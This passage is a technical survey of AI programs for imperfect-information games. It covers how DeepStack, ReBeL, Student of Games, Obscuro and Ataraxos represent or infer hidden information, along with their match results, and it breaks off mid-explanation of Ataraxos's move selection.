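Pluribus played in two experiments of 10,000 hands each. In one, a single professional played against five copies of the program. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each and together lost an average of 32.7 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 14.9 (p = 0.014). Only Elias's loss was statistically significant on its own. In the other experiment, one copy of Pluribus played against five humans at a time, drawn from 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million. Pluribus won an average of 47.7 mbb per hand, with a standard error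 of 25.0.

Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 for this second result, but they tested only whether Pluribus was better, not whether it differed in either direction. A two-sided 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97, so it just includes zero. The evidence for Pluribus is therefore weaker than the evidence for Libratus, and it would have been weaker still without a method that removes part of the luck from the scores. The method estimates what Pluribus would have won with each hand it could have held, using the policy it computes for all of them.

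As of 2026, the best programs are well ahead of the best humans at heads-up no-limit hold'em, and professionals study with commercial solvers that compute the same kind of ranges. Strong play no longer requires a supercomputer. In 2018, Brown and colleagues' program Modicum beat two earlier leading programs, including Baby Tartanian8, using a four-core processor and 16 GB of memory.

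## DeepStack: playing well without estimating the opponent's hand

DeepStack, built by researchers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, beat professional players at heads-up no-limit hold'em in late 2016, a few weeks before the Libratus match. In the paper that introduced it, Moravčík and colleagues state that their method, *continual re-solving*, never keeps track of the opponent's range. People often describe DeepStack as a program that infers its opponent's cards, and the paper's introduction can be read that way because it states that the right decision depends on what the opponent probably holds, which past actions reveal.

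The two statements are compatible, but only because "keeping track" of a range is different from using one.

### What DeepStack stores

DeepStack has no blueprint. Each time it has to act, it computes a policy for the current position, uses it for one action and throws it away. Between decisions it keeps only two lists of 1,326 numbers:

- its own range
- a *counterfactual value* for each hand the opponent could hold, meaning what the opponent could expect to win from here if they had played to reach this point with that hand

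The second list contains winnings, not the probabilities that make up a range. A pair of aces has a high counterfactual value before the public cards appear, however unlikely the opponent is to hold one.

At the start of a hand, DeepStack's own range is uniform, and the opponent's values are the expected winnings from being dealt each hand. Three rules then update the lists:

- When DeepStack acts, it replaces the opponent's values with the ones it has just computed for the chosen action, and updates its own range by Bayes' rule.
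- When a public card appears, it replaces the opponent's values with the ones its last calculation gave for that card, and removes from its own range every hand that contains the card.
- When the opponent acts, it changes nothing.

Under the last rule, DeepStack changes neither its own range nor the opponent's values when the opponent acts. Its range depends only on its own policy and the public cards, so an opponent's bet gives no reason to change it. The opponent's values can stay the same because each one already assumes that the opponent will choose the best action for that hand. If the opponent does so, the hand's value doesn't change. A worse action lowers the hand's value, but the stored value is still an upper bound, and Moravčík and colleagues prove that an upper bound of this kind does not make DeepStack more exploitable.

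This also lets DeepStack handle unusual bet sizes without rounding them to familiar ones, because the update doesn't use the bet. Neil Burch, one of DeepStack's developers, explains a drawback in *Time and Space* (2017). If the opponent makes a mistake, the old values for the opponent are too high, so the new policy may gain less from the mistake than the discarded one would have. It still does no worse than the discarded policy would have done against a perfect opponent.

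### Rebuilding a policy from upper bounds

Kuhn poker shows how such a list can replace an estimate of the opponent's hand. Suppose a program in the second seat holds the Queen and faces an opening bet, but has no record of how often to call. It has recorded that its own card was equally likely to be any of the three, and that the first player can expect −1 chip with a Jack, −1/3 with a Queen and +7/6 with a King.

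As before, it folds a Jack, calls with a King and calls with a Queen at some rate *c*. A first player who bets a Jack then earns −1/2 − (3/2)*c* on average, and one who bets a King earns 1 + *c*/2. Neither may exceed the remembered value:

−1/2 − (3/2)*c* ≤ −1, so *c* must be at least 1/3

1 + *c*/2 ≤ 7/6, so *c* must be at most 1/3

The program must call exactly a third of the time, the equilibrium rate. It found this rate without estimating how likely the opponent is to hold the Jack. It would get the same answer if the first player's equilibrium policy were never to bet, in which case Bayes' rule could not give a probability for the opponent's hand after a bet.

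Rough values still work, though less well. If the program stored −0.9 for the Jack and 1.2 for the King, it could call at any rate from 27% to 40%, and the worst rate would cost it 1/30 of a chip per hand against the best reply. Values that are too low can make the limits impossible to satisfy all at once. The solver still returns a policy in that case, and Burch shows that the extra exploitability is at most the total amount by which the values were too low.

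In hold'em there is one limit for each opponent hand, and DeepStack imposes these limits as safe subgame solving does, by letting the opponent take a fixed payoff instead of playing on. Brown and Sandholm note that re-solving was originally meant to save memory, since a program could store the values at the start of a subgame and reconstruct the policy when needed. DeepStack re-solves at every decision, so it never needs a complete policy. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (2018) extends the method to games other than poker, with an algorithm that stores the same two lists.

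### The exploitability theorem

Moravčík and colleagues prove that the exploitability of continual re-solving is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T.

Here T is the number of iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation in each re-solve. The second term covers the error from stopping before the solution is exact, and it halves when T quadruples. In the early rounds, DeepStack calculates ahead only to a certain point and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth from there. The error of these estimates, added up over the opponent's hands, is at most ε. More iterations don't reduce the ε term. The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the game.

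Each re-solve starts from values that the previous one produced, so errors accumulate. In the full version of the theorem, the bound grows in proportion to the number of re-solves. In Burch's earlier analysis of a related method, the error could multiply at each step, which would have made the guarantee useless in a long game.

The theorem does not quite apply to the program that played the professionals, which differs from the algorithm in two ways. To act within a few seconds, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, and Moravčík and colleagues say that the guarantee no longer holds as a result. The proof also requires the values that the opponent's best reply would earn. DeepStack instead uses the values from its own self-play because they did better in tests on smaller games.

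The evidence for the actual program is therefore experimental. Nobody can compute its exact exploitability, but a method called local best response gives a lower bound by playing against the program. It is given the program's action probabilities, uses Bayes' rule to work out the program's exact range, and picks the action that would be best if there were no further betting. Against three earlier programs, it won between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb per hand in its best settings, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750. Against DeepStack, it lost by more than 350 mbb per hand in every setting the researchers tried. A cleverer opponent might still exploit DeepStack, but the results show that a player with a perfectly correct belief about its opponent's cards can lose heavily to one that stores no such belief.

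### Where the opponent's range comes back

DeepStack's solver finds a policy by playing against a simulated opponent, whose range is arbitrary at first. In each iteration, the opponent either takes a fixed payment or plays on with each possible hand, depending on which has done better for that hand so far. The hands it plays on with form its range for the next iteration.

In the Kuhn example, an opponent holding the King plays on when the program calls too often, and one holding the Jack plays on when it calls too rarely. An opponent holding the Queen takes the payment, which earns −1/3, because betting earns −1/2. If the opponent plays on with the Jack and King at all in the solution, it does so three times as often with the King, so a program holding the Queen assigns probability 1/4 to the Jack. Bayes' rule gave the same probability for an equilibrium opponent, but here it follows from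 the limits.

Starting from nothing can take many iterations, so the program that played the professionals used a shortcut, which the paper's supplement describes. For its first action in a betting round, when the calculation is largest, DeepStack starts with an estimate of the opponent's range from its last re-solve of the previous round. What it does with the estimate depends on who acts first:

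- If the opponent has already acted in the new round, the solver deals the opponent a hand from a mixture of 90% estimated range and 10% uniform range. Every hand may still take its payment, so the guarantee survives.
- If DeepStack acts first, the solver forces the opponent to play on with a hand from the estimated range 90% of the time. In the other 10%, it deals a random hand and offers the payment as usual. This is faster, but it gives up the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

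In the second case, the opponent can only have checked or called since the last re-solve, so the estimate already accounts for that action. Burch tested a similar mixture in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game. Giving the estimated range any weight from 1% to 90% produced a less exploitable policy than either ignoring it or relying on it completely.

### The value network

Opponent ranges also appear in the inputs to DeepStack's neural network, because a poker hand's value depends on what both players could hold and on what each believes about the other. A chess program, by contrast, can stop calculating and assign a single number to the position. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) give the example of a player with the second-best possible hand against an opponent with the third-best. A player who knows this will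 win money, but one who thinks the opponent has the best hand may fold and lose money.

The network therefore takes as inputs both players' ranges and the pot size as a fraction of the players' chips. It groups similar hands into 1,000 clusters that depend on the public cards, so each range becomes 1,000 probabilities. Seven hidden layers of 500 units each turn these inputs into a counterfactual value for every hand of both players, as a fraction of the pot. A final step adjusts the values so that one player's expected winnings equal the other's expected losses. Because the ranges change with every iteration of the solver, DeepStack has to run the network again each time.

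DeepStack uses two main networks, one for positions just after the first three public cards and one for positions just after the fourth. A third network speeds up calculations before any public cards appear. From the third betting round on, DeepStack calculates to the end of the hand, so it doesn't need a network.

Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks on random positions and used no human games. To create a range, they sorted the hands by strength, split the total probability at random between the weaker half and the stronger half, and repeated the split within each half until every hand had a probability. They deliberately included many ranges that would never occur in sensible play, because the solver passes through strange ranges on its way to a solution and needs reasonable values for them too.

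The researchers solved 10 million positions for the later network, which took over 175 years of processor time. They then used that network to help solve 1 million positions for the earlier one. On positions not used in training, the average error (measured as Huber loss) was 0.026 of the pot for the later network and 0.034 for the earlier one.

The network takes a belief about the players' cards as input and returns the value of each hand under that belief. Its inputs don't include the betting, so it can't infer anyone's cards from how they bet.

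### Does DeepStack infer hidden cards?

The argument that DeepStack doesn't infer the opponent's cards from their behaviour is that this behaviour never changes a belief about the cards. Its stored lists contain no probabilities for the opponent's cards, and they stay the same when the opponent acts. DeepStack derives any opponent range it uses during a calculation from those lists, then discards it.

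The claim about the stored lists is correct, but the opponent's action still affects the ranges. DeepStack re-solves from the actual position, including any bet, and the action changes which hands are worth playing on with. In Kuhn poker, the rebuilt range after a bet contains no Queens. After a check, the same stored values allow Queens, because checking a Queen earns the full −1/3.

Continual re-solving as a method takes every range from the stored lists, but the program that played the professionals did not. At the start of a round, it used an estimated range from an earlier calculation, and when it acted first, its new calculation usually required the opponent to play a hand from that range. This is ordinary behavioural inference that assumes the opponent follows DeepStack's own solution.

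A good reply to the argument is that DeepStack rebuilds a belief at every decision instead of storing one. Moravčík and colleagues themselves write that re-solving essentially reconstructs a suitable range. Brown and colleagues call the input to DeepStack's network a "joint belief state", meaning a probability distribution for each player over the situations the player can't tell apart.

The reply is correct, but the rebuilt belief describes the hands with which a player who makes no mistakes could have reached this position. The solver finds it by searching for a range against which its own policy holds up, without using evidence about the actual opponent. If a beginner bets every Queen in Kuhn poker, the rebuilt range after a bet will still contain no Queens, even after a thousand hands. Moravčík and colleagues call DeepStack's strategy static because the same position always leads to the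 same action probabilities.

DeepStack's developers deliberately designed it to play without estimating a particular opponent's hand. Martin Schmid, one of the DeepStack paper's two lead authors, explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) that an optimal policy's guarantee holds against every opponent, so there is no need to work out what kind of opponent one is facing. DeepStack does briefly work out what a perfect player could hold, as part of deciding what to do. But it is misleading to say that it infers what its opponent holds, if that means reading a particular player.

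### The match against 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professional players from 17 countries. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands between 7 November and 12 December 2016, and the best three finishers won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 completed all 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. The 33 players played 44,852 hands in total.

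DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with a 95% interval of ±220. Adjusting for luck with a method called AIVAT gave 486 ± 40. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizeable margin.

Against the 11 players who finished, DeepStack won by 394 mbb per hand, and its lead over 10 of them was statistically significant. The eleventh, Martin Sturc, lost by 70 ± 119 mbb per hand after the adjustment for luck.

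Individual results varied widely around the average. Two of the 11 players who finished lost about 1,000 mbb per hand, more than if they had folded every hand. With only three modest prizes, the players at the bottom had little reason to concentrate, and some played several hands at once. DeepStack's margin, more than three times that of Libratus, isn't evidence that it was stronger, because Libratus faced specialists who were playing for far more money.

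### Criticism and Supremus

In 2018, Brown and colleagues described DeepStack's opponents as "non-elite" and pointed out that nobody had shown it beating the best earlier programs, even though its training took over a million core hours. Their own program, Modicum, beat those programs after only 700 core hours of preparation. It needed less computation partly because it uses only the values of a few opponent policies against one fixed blueprint, whereas DeepStack's network has to learn values for every possible pair of ranges.

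Zarick and colleagues, including Noam Brown, tested DeepStack's strength more directly. They rebuilt the program from its published description and had it play 150,000 hands against Slumbot, which uses a precomputed policy and won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The rebuilt DeepStack lost by 63 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 40. The loss is less than two standard errors from zero, so it could be bad luck, but a program far stronger than its rivals would be unlikely to get this result.

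The copy wasn't exact, because the original paper didn't fully describe how DeepStack handles the third betting round and the team used their own network for that round. Their other main networks had smaller errors than the original's, and the copy did slightly better than the original against local best response, so there is no obvious sign that it was weaker. The team also observed that many of DeepStack's human opponents had played far from sound strategy.

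Slumbot doesn't search for its opponents' weaknesses, so even a program with a very exploitable policy can hold its own against it. Slumbot's result is therefore consistent with the exploitability tests, in which local best response beat a 2016 version of Slumbot by 4,020 mbb per hand and couldn't beat DeepStack at all.

Zarick and colleagues then built Supremus, an improved version of DeepStack. It considers more bet sizes, uses a faster solver that runs entirely on a graphics card, and adds a network for the final betting round. They trained its networks on 50 million positions for the final round, 20 million for the third and 5 million for the second. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 44. Like DeepStack, it uses continual re-solving, so the rebuilt DeepStack's weakness came from how it carried out the method, not from the lack of a stored belief.

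## ReBeL and its successors: the belief as the state of the game

DeepStack's value network takes both players' ranges as input, but its developers trained it on randomly generated ranges. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), which makes the ranges part of the position itself. ReBeL moves from one pair of ranges to the next much as a chess program moves from one board position to the next, and it learns the value of each pair from self-play.

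### Why a position without beliefs has no single value

A chess program can choose a move by looking one move ahead and comparing the values of the resulting positions. Brown and colleagues show how this fails when information is hidden, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose Scissors. The second player chooses after the first, without seeing the first player's choice.

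The equilibrium policy for both players is to choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. Each choice earns zero on average against this policy. A program that moves first and looks one move ahead therefore values all three resulting positions at zero, so it cannot find the 40/40/20 mixture.

The position "the first player has chosen Rock" has no value of its own, because its value depends on how often the first player chooses Rock. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors, and the second player knows them, the first player's average result is the smallest of three numbers:

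- *p* − 2*s*, if the second player replies with Rock
- 2*s* − *r*, if the reply is Paper
- 2*r* − 2*p*, if the reply is Scissors

| First player's Rock / Paper / Scissors | Second player's best reply | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | Paper | −1 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | Paper | −1/2 |
| 1/3 each | Rock | −1/3 |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | Any | 0 |

Each set of probabilities now has exactly one value, and the equilibrium policy is the one with the highest.

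### The referee game

Brown and colleagues describe a game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. They then change the rules so that only a referee sees the cards. On their turn, players announce how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, a total of 52 × 3 = 156 probabilities. The referee picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card, and tells both players the action. Both can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player holds each card.

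In Kuhn poker, the first player might announce "bet a third of the time with the Jack, never with the Queen, always with the King". If the referee then reports a bet, the first player's range becomes 25% Jack and 75% King; after a check, it becomes 40% Jack and 60% Queen. Both players calculate the same numbers, so neither knows anything in this game that the other doesn't.

Brown and colleagues call the two games strategically identical, on the assumption that each player knows the other's policy anyway. A *public belief state* describes a position in the referee's version. It consists of

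- the public state, which is everything that all players have observed
- for each player, a probability distribution over the private information that player could have, given the public state and the assumed policies

In the 52-card game this takes 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Like Pluribus's ranges, they describe what an outside observer would believe.

The value of a public belief state is the average value of the situations it allows, weighted by their probabilities, when both players play an equilibrium from there on. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this value is unique. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why a value network needs the public belief state as its input. If the input is only the public history, the position has no well-defined value, and if the input includes a player's actual card, the network evaluates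 a position the opponent cannot respond to.

The two games are not quite equivalent, though. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that an equilibrium of the game with announcements may not be an equilibrium of the original game. The coin-toss game showed the same problem. Once the first player has announced an equilibrium policy, every reply earns the same, so a predictable reply looks as good as a balanced one. A program that uses public belief states therefore needs another way to keep its replies balanced. ReBeL uses randomness, while Sokota and colleagues change the objective slightly, to a "regularised" equilibrium that doesn't have this problem and can be made as close to an ordinary equilibrium as one likes.

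### ReBeL's training loop

ReBeL trains by playing against itself. From the current public belief state, it repeats these steps until the game ends:

1. It builds a subgame that covers the next few actions. In poker, the subgame runs to the end of the current betting round.
2. It solves the subgame with many iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation. As in DeepStack, each iteration's policy determines both players' ranges at every point where the subgame stops, and the value network estimates what each hand is worth there under those ranges.
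3. It averages the values of each hand at the start of the subgame over all iterations, and adds them to the value network's training data. It can also add the policies it has found to the training data of a policy network, which gives later calculations a better starting point.
4. It picks one of the iterations at random and plays that iteration's policy to a point where the subgame stops. The ranges there become the next public belief state.

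During training, one of the players also makes a random move a quarter of the time, so that the network sees unusual positions.

The value network starts untrained, but subgames that reach the end of a hand use the real payoffs, so its estimates can improve there first and then at earlier positions. ReBeL picks a random iteration in step 4 because the solver queries the network on the ranges from every iteration, including those produced by poor policies. Brown and colleagues prove that if the network could store every example perfectly, the error in its values would shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations.

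Brown and colleagues compare training on random ranges to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. They tested it against ReBeL's self-play training in a shortened form of hold'em that begins in the third betting round. Self-play reached about the same exploitability as 125 iterations of regret minimisation on the whole game, while a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. This isn't a fair test of DeepStack itself, which grouped similar hands together and generated its random ranges more carefully, but ReBeL needed neither aid. Of the 2,660 inputs to ReBeL's value network, 2,652 are the probabilities of each player's 1,326 possible hands, and the other eight describe the public cards, the pot and whose turn it is.

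### Playing someone whose policy is unknown

In self-play, ReBeL has access to both players' policies and can calculate the exact ranges. A human opponent's policy is unknown, so ReBeL has to assume one to calculate ranges.

The simplest choice is the policy that ReBeL has just calculated for the opponent, but this is unsafe subgame solving again. Suppose ReBeL plays second in the modified rock-paper-scissors and calculates the first player's policy as 40.01% Rock, 39.99% Paper and 20% Scissors. Always playing Paper is a best reply to that policy. An opponent who knows how ReBeL works can then play Scissors and win two points every time.

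Libratus and DeepStack guard against this with fixed payoffs that limit what each opposing hand can win. ReBeL instead uses the same procedure in play as in training. It picks a random iteration of its calculation, assumes that both players followed the policy from that iteration, and carries the resulting ranges forward. In some iterations the first player chooses Rock slightly too often, and in others Paper or Scissors, so ReBeL's best reply varies. ReBeL can play Rock with certainty after a given pick, as long as it does so 40% of the time overall. Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL's policy, averaged over the random choice, is close to an equilibrium if the value network is accurate. This holds even if the opponent knows the whole algorithm, provided they don't know which iteration ReBeL picked. Early iterations can be very poor, so ReBeL picks later ones more often.

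The ranges that ReBeL uses in a particular hand come from one randomly chosen step of a calculation about how ReBeL itself would play. They contain no evidence about the opponent's habits and are not ReBeL's best estimate of what the opponent holds.

### Results in poker and Liar's Dice

ReBeL played 7,500 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals in the Libratus match. It won by 165 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 69. Libratus had beaten Kim by only 29, but with an error of about 78, so the two results don't show that ReBeL is stronger. ReBeL also beat two other programs, Slumbot by 45 ± 5 and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by much more. ReBeL's main advantage is that it needs less knowledge of poker. It still relies on a list of typical bet sizes chosen by humans, but it treats every hand separately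 and uses one value network for the whole game.

Brown and colleagues also tested ReBeL on Liar's Dice. Each player secretly rolls dice, and the players take turns making higher bids about how many dice on the table show a certain face. When one player challenges a bid, both reveal their dice to check it. ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.015 with one five-sided die each, 0.024 with one six-sided die each and 0.017 with two three-sided dice each. Solving the whole game directly did better, at 0.001 or 0.002, but was only possible because these versions are so small.

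### Student of Games and a fugitive in London

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) uses public belief states in a single algorithm that plays chess, Go, hold'em and Scotland Yard. In chess and Go nothing is hidden, so each belief is certain and the public belief state is just the board.

In the board game Scotland Yard, one player is the fugitive Mr X, who moves between 199 locations on a map of London. The other side controls five detectives, who have 24 rounds to catch him. They see his location only in certain rounds, but every round they learn whether he took a taxi, a bus or the underground. The hidden state is his location, which changes as he moves, and his actions are only partly public, unlike a poker player's.

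The belief about Mr X consists of 199 probabilities, one for each location. Suppose, with invented percentages, that he has just shown himself and then takes a taxi, which could have taken him to any of three locations. Under the assumed policy, he goes to them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. In the next round he takes the underground. The first location has no station, which rules it out. If he would take the underground 20% of the time from the second location and 80% from the third under the assumed policy, their weights are 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The probability that he set off from the third location therefore rises from 10% to 57%. The program then spreads these probabilities along the underground lines to get his possible new locations. A detective who moves to a location without catching him rules out that location too.

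Student of Games differs from ReBeL in two main ways. It expands its search tree as it calculates, putting more effort into promising moves. It also uses safe re-solving with fixed payoffs, as DeepStack does, so it can search longer in a match than it did in training, whereas ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search in both. To speed up re-solving, Student of Games takes half of the opponent's range from its previous search.

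In Scotland Yard, Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot, the strongest earlier program, using 400 simulations per move to PimBot's 10 million. PimBot guesses complete positions and searches each one, and ten times as many simulations did not improve its results. In hold'em, Student of Games beat Slumbot by only 7 mbb per hand, a smaller margin than ReBeL's. At Go, it was much weaker than AlphaZero, winning 2 of 400 games. Schmid and colleagues think this weakness may come from using an algorithm that can also handle hidden information.

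### The size of a full belief

A public belief state needs one probability for each private situation that each player could be in. If every probability takes four bytes, these are the sizes:

| Game | Possible hidden states | Probabilities in a full belief | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland Yard | 199 locations for Mr X | 200 (including 1 for the detectives, whose positions are public) | 800 bytes |
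| Hold'em | 1,326 hands per player | 2,652 | 11 kilobytes |
| Stratego, after setup | 1.4 × 10^33 arrangements per player | 2.8 × 10^33 | 1.1 × 10^34 bytes |

A computer that could update a billion billion probabilities per second would need about 90 million years to apply Bayes' rule once to the Stratego belief. The number of possible arrangements falls as the players reveal pieces. Ten unknown pieces of ten different types have 3,628,800 possible arrangements, which a computer can easily list, but much of the game is over by then.

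A much shorter description would give each piece a separate probability for each of the 12 types, or 480 numbers per player. It leaves out how the pieces depend on each other, so it isn't a full belief. If two pieces each have a 50% chance of being the Marshal, the 480 numbers don't show that exactly one of them must be. They also don't show that the pieces around a likely Flag are probably Bombs only if that piece really is the Flag.

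The theoretical guarantees also get weaker as the hidden state grows. Schmid and colleagues prove that the exploitability of Student of Games is at most

(5D + 2) × (Fε + NU√(A/T)).

Here D is the number of times the program re-solves during a game, T is the number of iterations in each re-solve, and ε is the error of the value network. F is the number of positions at the edge of the search tree, A is the largest number of available actions, and U is the largest possible difference in value between two policies. N is the number of information sets inside the tree, with a separate one for every hand a player could hold at each position. With ten times as many possible hands, N is ten times as large, and T must be a hundred times as large to keep the last term the same.

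A program cannot, in general, divide the problem into smaller parts, because Kovařík and colleagues prove that optimal values can depend on everything consistent with the public information. It can still simplify the game. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles that uses a search like that of Student of Games, but assumes that the opponent already knows the hidden details of the program's own team, so the program only has to track the opponent's secrets. This assumption is cautious because it makes the game harder for the program, but it also means that the program never takes advantage of what the opponent doesn't know.

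### Fog of War chess

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess without public belief states. In this variant, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can legally move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king.

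The number of positions a player considers possible can go from hundreds to millions and back within a few moves. In 1,000 test games the average was 17,264, which a computer can list. But almost nothing in this game is public, so a public belief state is enormous. If White can't tell position A from position B, and Black can't tell B from C, a program that solves A with public beliefs must also include C, even if both players know that the real position isn't C. Zhang and Sandholm found that nine such steps connect two quite different positions, each reached after only two moves per side. They also describe a blocked position in which each player could have arranged their pieces behind the pawns in about 2 × 10^9 ways, so the public belief would have to cover about 4 × 10^18 combinations.

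Obscuro's method, *knowledge-limited subgame solving*, cuts this chain short. It keeps the positions consistent with Obscuro's observations and the positions that the opponent might consider possible if any of those were the real one, and drops everything further along the chain.

For example, if a program in the second seat of Kuhn poker has the Queen, the first player could have the Jack or the King. A first player with the Jack would think that the program might have the King, and one with the King would think that it might have the Jack. The program therefore keeps four of the six deals and drops the two in which the first player has the Queen. Solving this smaller game still gives the correct calling rate for the Queen, one third, but it gives the wrong bluffing rate for the Jack, which the program doesn't hold. The second player should bluff with the Jack a third of the time after a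 check, mainly to make a Queen fold, and in the smaller game the first player never has a Queen. In other games, an error like this can affect the decision the program actually faces, so the method has no worst-case guarantee.

On each turn, Obscuro works as follows:

1. It lists every position that is consistent with what it has seen so far. This is pure deduction.
2. It keeps the relevant part of its search tree from the previous turn. If the tree contains fewer than 256 of the listed positions, it adds others at random until there are 256, or until the list runs out.
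3. For each position it adds, it assumes that the opponent can see the whole board. It makes no such assumption for the positions already in the tree.
4. It searches for an equilibrium in the resulting game and expands the tree as it goes. At the edge of the tree, the ordinary chess program Stockfish evaluates each position as if both players could see everything.

Step 2 ignores how likely each position is, but Obscuro uses a little behavioural inference in step 4. When it solves with fixed payoffs, it sets half of the weight on the opponent's possible situations using the policy it calculated for the opponent on the previous turn, and spreads the other half evenly. Obscuro scored 53.3% over 10,000 games against a version that spread all the weight evenly, a small but real improvement.

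The Stockfish evaluations are a compromise with the argument that positions have no value without beliefs. The search above them accounts for what each player knows, typically looking about 11 moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately). This lets Obscuro bluff. In one game it captured a piece with an unprotected bishop, because the opponent couldn't see Obscuro's queen and had to worry that it was defending the bishop. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the compromise works because the game is so similar to ordinary chess.

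Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the best earlier program. It won 97 of 100 games against humans of various strengths, not counting 17 that the researchers excluded for reasons such as lost connections. Running on a six-core desktop computer, it then beat the top-ranked player on chess.com by 16 games to 4 (p = 0.012).

Obscuro stores the full list of possible positions, though not a probability for each one. That is practical for thousands or even millions of positions, but Stratego has far too many. Sokota and colleagues avoid the list in their Stratego program, Ataraxos, by training a neural network to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces.

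## Belief networks: learning to guess the hidden pieces

A computer can't store 10^33 probabilities, so a program can instead base its decision on a few dozen well-chosen guesses. Ataraxos (2025, revised in 2026), the first Stratego program to play better than the best humans, gets its guesses from a *belief network*, a neural network trained to predict the hidden state from what a player has observed.

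### Training on games with known answers

Ataraxos first learns through self-play. A setup network arranges the pieces, and a move network chooses moves and estimates who will win. Sokota and colleagues then had the finished networks play more games against themselves and trained the belief network on every position in those games. The simulator records both players' pieces, so the true types are always available for training. The belief network takes one player's view of the position and outputs probabilities for the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. For each hidden piece, the network's penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the true type.

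On average, this penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If a position came up 1,000 times in self-play and a certain piece was the Marshal in 440 of them, the best prediction would be 44%. Bayes' rule would give the same answer, because the frequencies already reflect how often the setup network puts a Marshal there and how often the move network then moves it as observed. The belief network approximates the result without calculating either factor.

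The belief network has 57 million parameters, almost four times as many as the move network. Training it took four days on four graphics processors, compared with a week on 16 for the networks that play the game. The whole program cost less than $8,000 to train.

### Predicting one piece at a time

Separate probabilities for each piece don't capture how the pieces depend on each other, so a program that samples from them can produce impossible arrangements. If only a Marshal and a Scout are still hidden, and each is equally likely to be in either place, a program that samples each place separately will put down two Marshals a quarter of the time and two Scouts another quarter.

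Ataraxos's belief network goes through the hidden pieces row by row, and each prediction takes the types already drawn as input. If it draws a Marshal for the first piece, it can give the second a 100% chance of being the Scout. The probability of a complete arrangement is a product:

P(all types) = P(first type) × P(second type, given the first) × P(third type, given the first two) × …

Such networks are called *autoregressive*. Language models write text the same way, one part of a word at a time. Sampling the types of all 40 pieces takes 40 predictions of 12 probabilities each, or 480 numbers. During training, the network receives the true types of the earlier pieces, not its own guesses.

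A simpler program could predict each piece separately and discard any arrangement with the wrong set of pieces. This would remove the second Marshal, but other errors would remain. Suppose the hidden pieces are a Flag, a Bomb and two Miners, with two pieces side by side in the left corner and two in the right. The opponent always puts the Flag in a corner square with the Bomb beside it, and chooses each side equally often. Separate predictions give each corner square a 50% chance of holding the Flag and each neighbouring square a 50% chance of holding the Bomb, with Miners otherwise. Four of the 16 possible draws contain the right pieces, and all four are equally likely. In two of them, the Flag and Bomb are on opposite sides of the board, which this opponent never does. An autoregressive network can learn that the Bomb goes beside the Flag.

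### The hand-built inputs

The belief network receives a set of ten-by-ten grids rather than the full list of moves. Sokota and colleagues chose what the grids contain: 455 describe the board and its history, and 32 record the latest moves.

Twelve of them give the probability that each enemy piece is of each type, assuming the opponent chose both setup and moves at random. These probabilities account for the pieces already revealed and the fact that Bombs and Flags don't move, so the network starts with roughly what a player could work out by deduction alone. Another twelve give the same probabilities for the player's own pieces, as seen by the opponent.

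Many of the other grids record behaviour. For each piece, they show

- whether it has ever moved next to an enemy piece, and whether that piece was hidden or of a known type
- whether it has ever moved away from such a threat
- whether it has ever stood next to an enemy piece and declined to attack
- whether it has ever moved up to protect another piece, or another piece has protected it

For instance, if an unknown piece once approached a known General, the grids still show this a hundred moves later. The designers therefore decided which kinds of behaviour might reveal a piece's type, and the network learned how much each one reveals.

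Apart from the last 32 moves, these records show whether something has ever happened, but not when or how often. Sokota and colleagues found that belief networks predicted much better for the same amount of computing when they could also process the game over time. Some used temporal attention, which compares positions from different moments, and others used recurrence, which carries an internal memory from move to move. The version of Ataraxos that played the matches had neither, so its belief network probably missed some of the evidence in its opponents' moves. The same change did not help the move network as much, partly because it slowed training and used more memory.

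### How Ataraxos chooses a move

On each turn, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It draws about 1,000/*n* arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network, where *n* is the number of legal moves. With 20 legal moves, that makes 50 arrangements.
2. It tries every legal move on every arrangement. After each one, the move network plays both sides for another 39 moves.
3. The move network estimates the outcome from the position reached, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Ataraxos averages these estimates for each legal move.
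4. It shifts the move network's original probabilities towards the moves with higher averages, then picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

The fourth step uses this formula:

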